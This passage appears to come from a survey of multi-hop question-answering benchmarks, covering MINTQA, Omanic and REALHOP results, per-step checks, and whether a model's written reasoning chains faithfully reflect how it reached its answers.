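Even when a benchmark uses recent sources, a model can answer some types of question without reading them. Without the papers, Qwen2.5-72B answered 7% to 26% of the multi-hop questions correctly, depending on the field, the type of chain and the prompt. But it got 56% to 92% of the counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change if some detail were different. The reference answers to these are deliberately cautious, so a sensible general reply may often match them. A basic search lowered the scores on these questions to between 23% and 49%. An overall average would mix questions that require the papers with others that a model can answer from general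 knowledge.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MINTQA*, compared copies of Wikidata from June 2021 and June 2024, and counted a fact as new if it appeared only in the later copy. GPT-4o correctly answered 21.17% of the one-hop questions about new facts from memory, compared with 77.79% in a separate set built around how often facts appear in Wikipedia. With documents, the best model's overall accuracy was 62.33%. This definition of "new" is loose because it includes old facts added to Wikidata late and events from 2022 that a model could have read about.

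MINTQA also shows that when a model lacks the facts, its multi-hop score reveals little about its reasoning. If GPT-4o knew each new fact with probability 0.21 and combined facts perfectly, it would still get only about 4% of two-hop questions right, which would look like a complete failure to reason.

### Checking each step

If a benchmark includes a sub-question for every hop, the tester can see where a model goes wrong. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes sub-questions for 967 four-hop questions, and ten annotators spent about 300 hours checking them. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968. The number is how many three-person committees a group of seven can form. The answers to the sub-questions are, in order, Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

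Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written reasoning had the best result in March 2026, at 73.11%. The table compares results on full questions with results on the last sub-question alone, when the model already had the correct answers to the earlier ones. Both have the same four options, so the difference shows how much a model loses by having to work out the earlier steps itself.

| Model | Last step, direct (%) | Full question, direct (%) | Last step, written reasoning (%) | Full question, written reasoning (%) |
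|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 49.2 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.5 | 55.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.2 | 44.9 | 78.4 | 72.6 |

Written reasoning cut this loss from 13–21 points to 6–9. It also improved performance on the last step, which was now the largest source of error. Gu, Tong and colleagues see the difficulty of the last step as a bottleneck in combining several facts. Their example doesn't support that reading very well, because the last step may just be a harder question. Once a model knows that the country is Ireland and the number is 35, all that remains is to subtract 35 from 1968 and remember which party was founded in the resulting year.

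The composability results are clearer. Without written reasoning, models got only about 60% of the full questions right even when they had answered all four sub-questions correctly. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 percentage points in this group, but made almost no difference when the model had missed three of the four sub-questions. So written steps helped models use facts they had, but did not supply missing ones. The 60% is approximate because lucky guesses affect results on both the sub-questions and the full questions.

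Tao and colleagues' REALHOP questions use invented names and include complete false chains. On the MuSiQue-based versions, 64% to 70% of the three models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a false chain. In the Salt Road example, that would be like following the producer to Tesk instead of the director to Lorvik. When these models were wrong, they had usually followed a chain to its end but chosen a wrong relation along the way. Unlike error-specific distractors, false chains can make this kind of error detectable even when the question has no answer options.

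Tao and colleagues also point out that their evidence-removal test can show that a model needed a passage, but not whether the model used the hop internally as the builder intended.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A written chain may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it seems to offer more direct evidence. If a model writes that Petrell directed The Salt Road and was born in Lorvik, it appears to have combined the right facts, but it may have reached the answer another way and then written a plausible explanation. Tao and colleagues call written chains an unreliable guide to which evidence a model depends on, citing earlier studies of unfaithful explanations.

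The results for immediate answers strengthen this objection. A model that can often answer two-hop questions without writing any steps may have selected Lorvik before it writes the first one. The chain can also contain errors even when the answer is correct. For example, a model might reach the correct city by writing that Ivo Marsh directed the film and was born in Lorvik, both of which are false.

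The large gains from written reasoning in *Omanic* suggest that writing helps the model reach answers it didn't already have, but they don't prove that the content of the steps is responsible. Greenblatt found that adding irrelevant numbers counting up to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Some of the benefit of writing may therefore come from the extra computation that any additional text allows.

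A tester can separate the effect of the written steps' content from the effect of their length by comparing them with filler of about the same length. The tester can also change one step and let the model continue. If the tester replaces Petrell with Marsh in the written chain and the model still answers Lorvik, the model probably didn't rely on that step. If the answer changes to Tesk, the step did affect the result. But the model might have reached the original answer without writing that step, so this check is more informative on questions that the model can't answer immediately.

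For some purposes, a correct answer is enough. Someone who wants to know where a film's director was born doesn't need the model to have reasoned in two hops, and a company choosing between search systems can compare their accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. In an unlearning test, a model fails if it recovers the removed fact, regardless of how it does so.

How a model reached a correct answer matters when the tester wants to predict its performance on different questions. A model that remembers the birthplaces of famous directors may do well on a film benchmark but badly on a company's private records, where it has to combine facts it has never seen together. The method also matters when safety researchers test how well a model reasons without writing out its steps, because they would overestimate that ability if the model had remembered the final answer.
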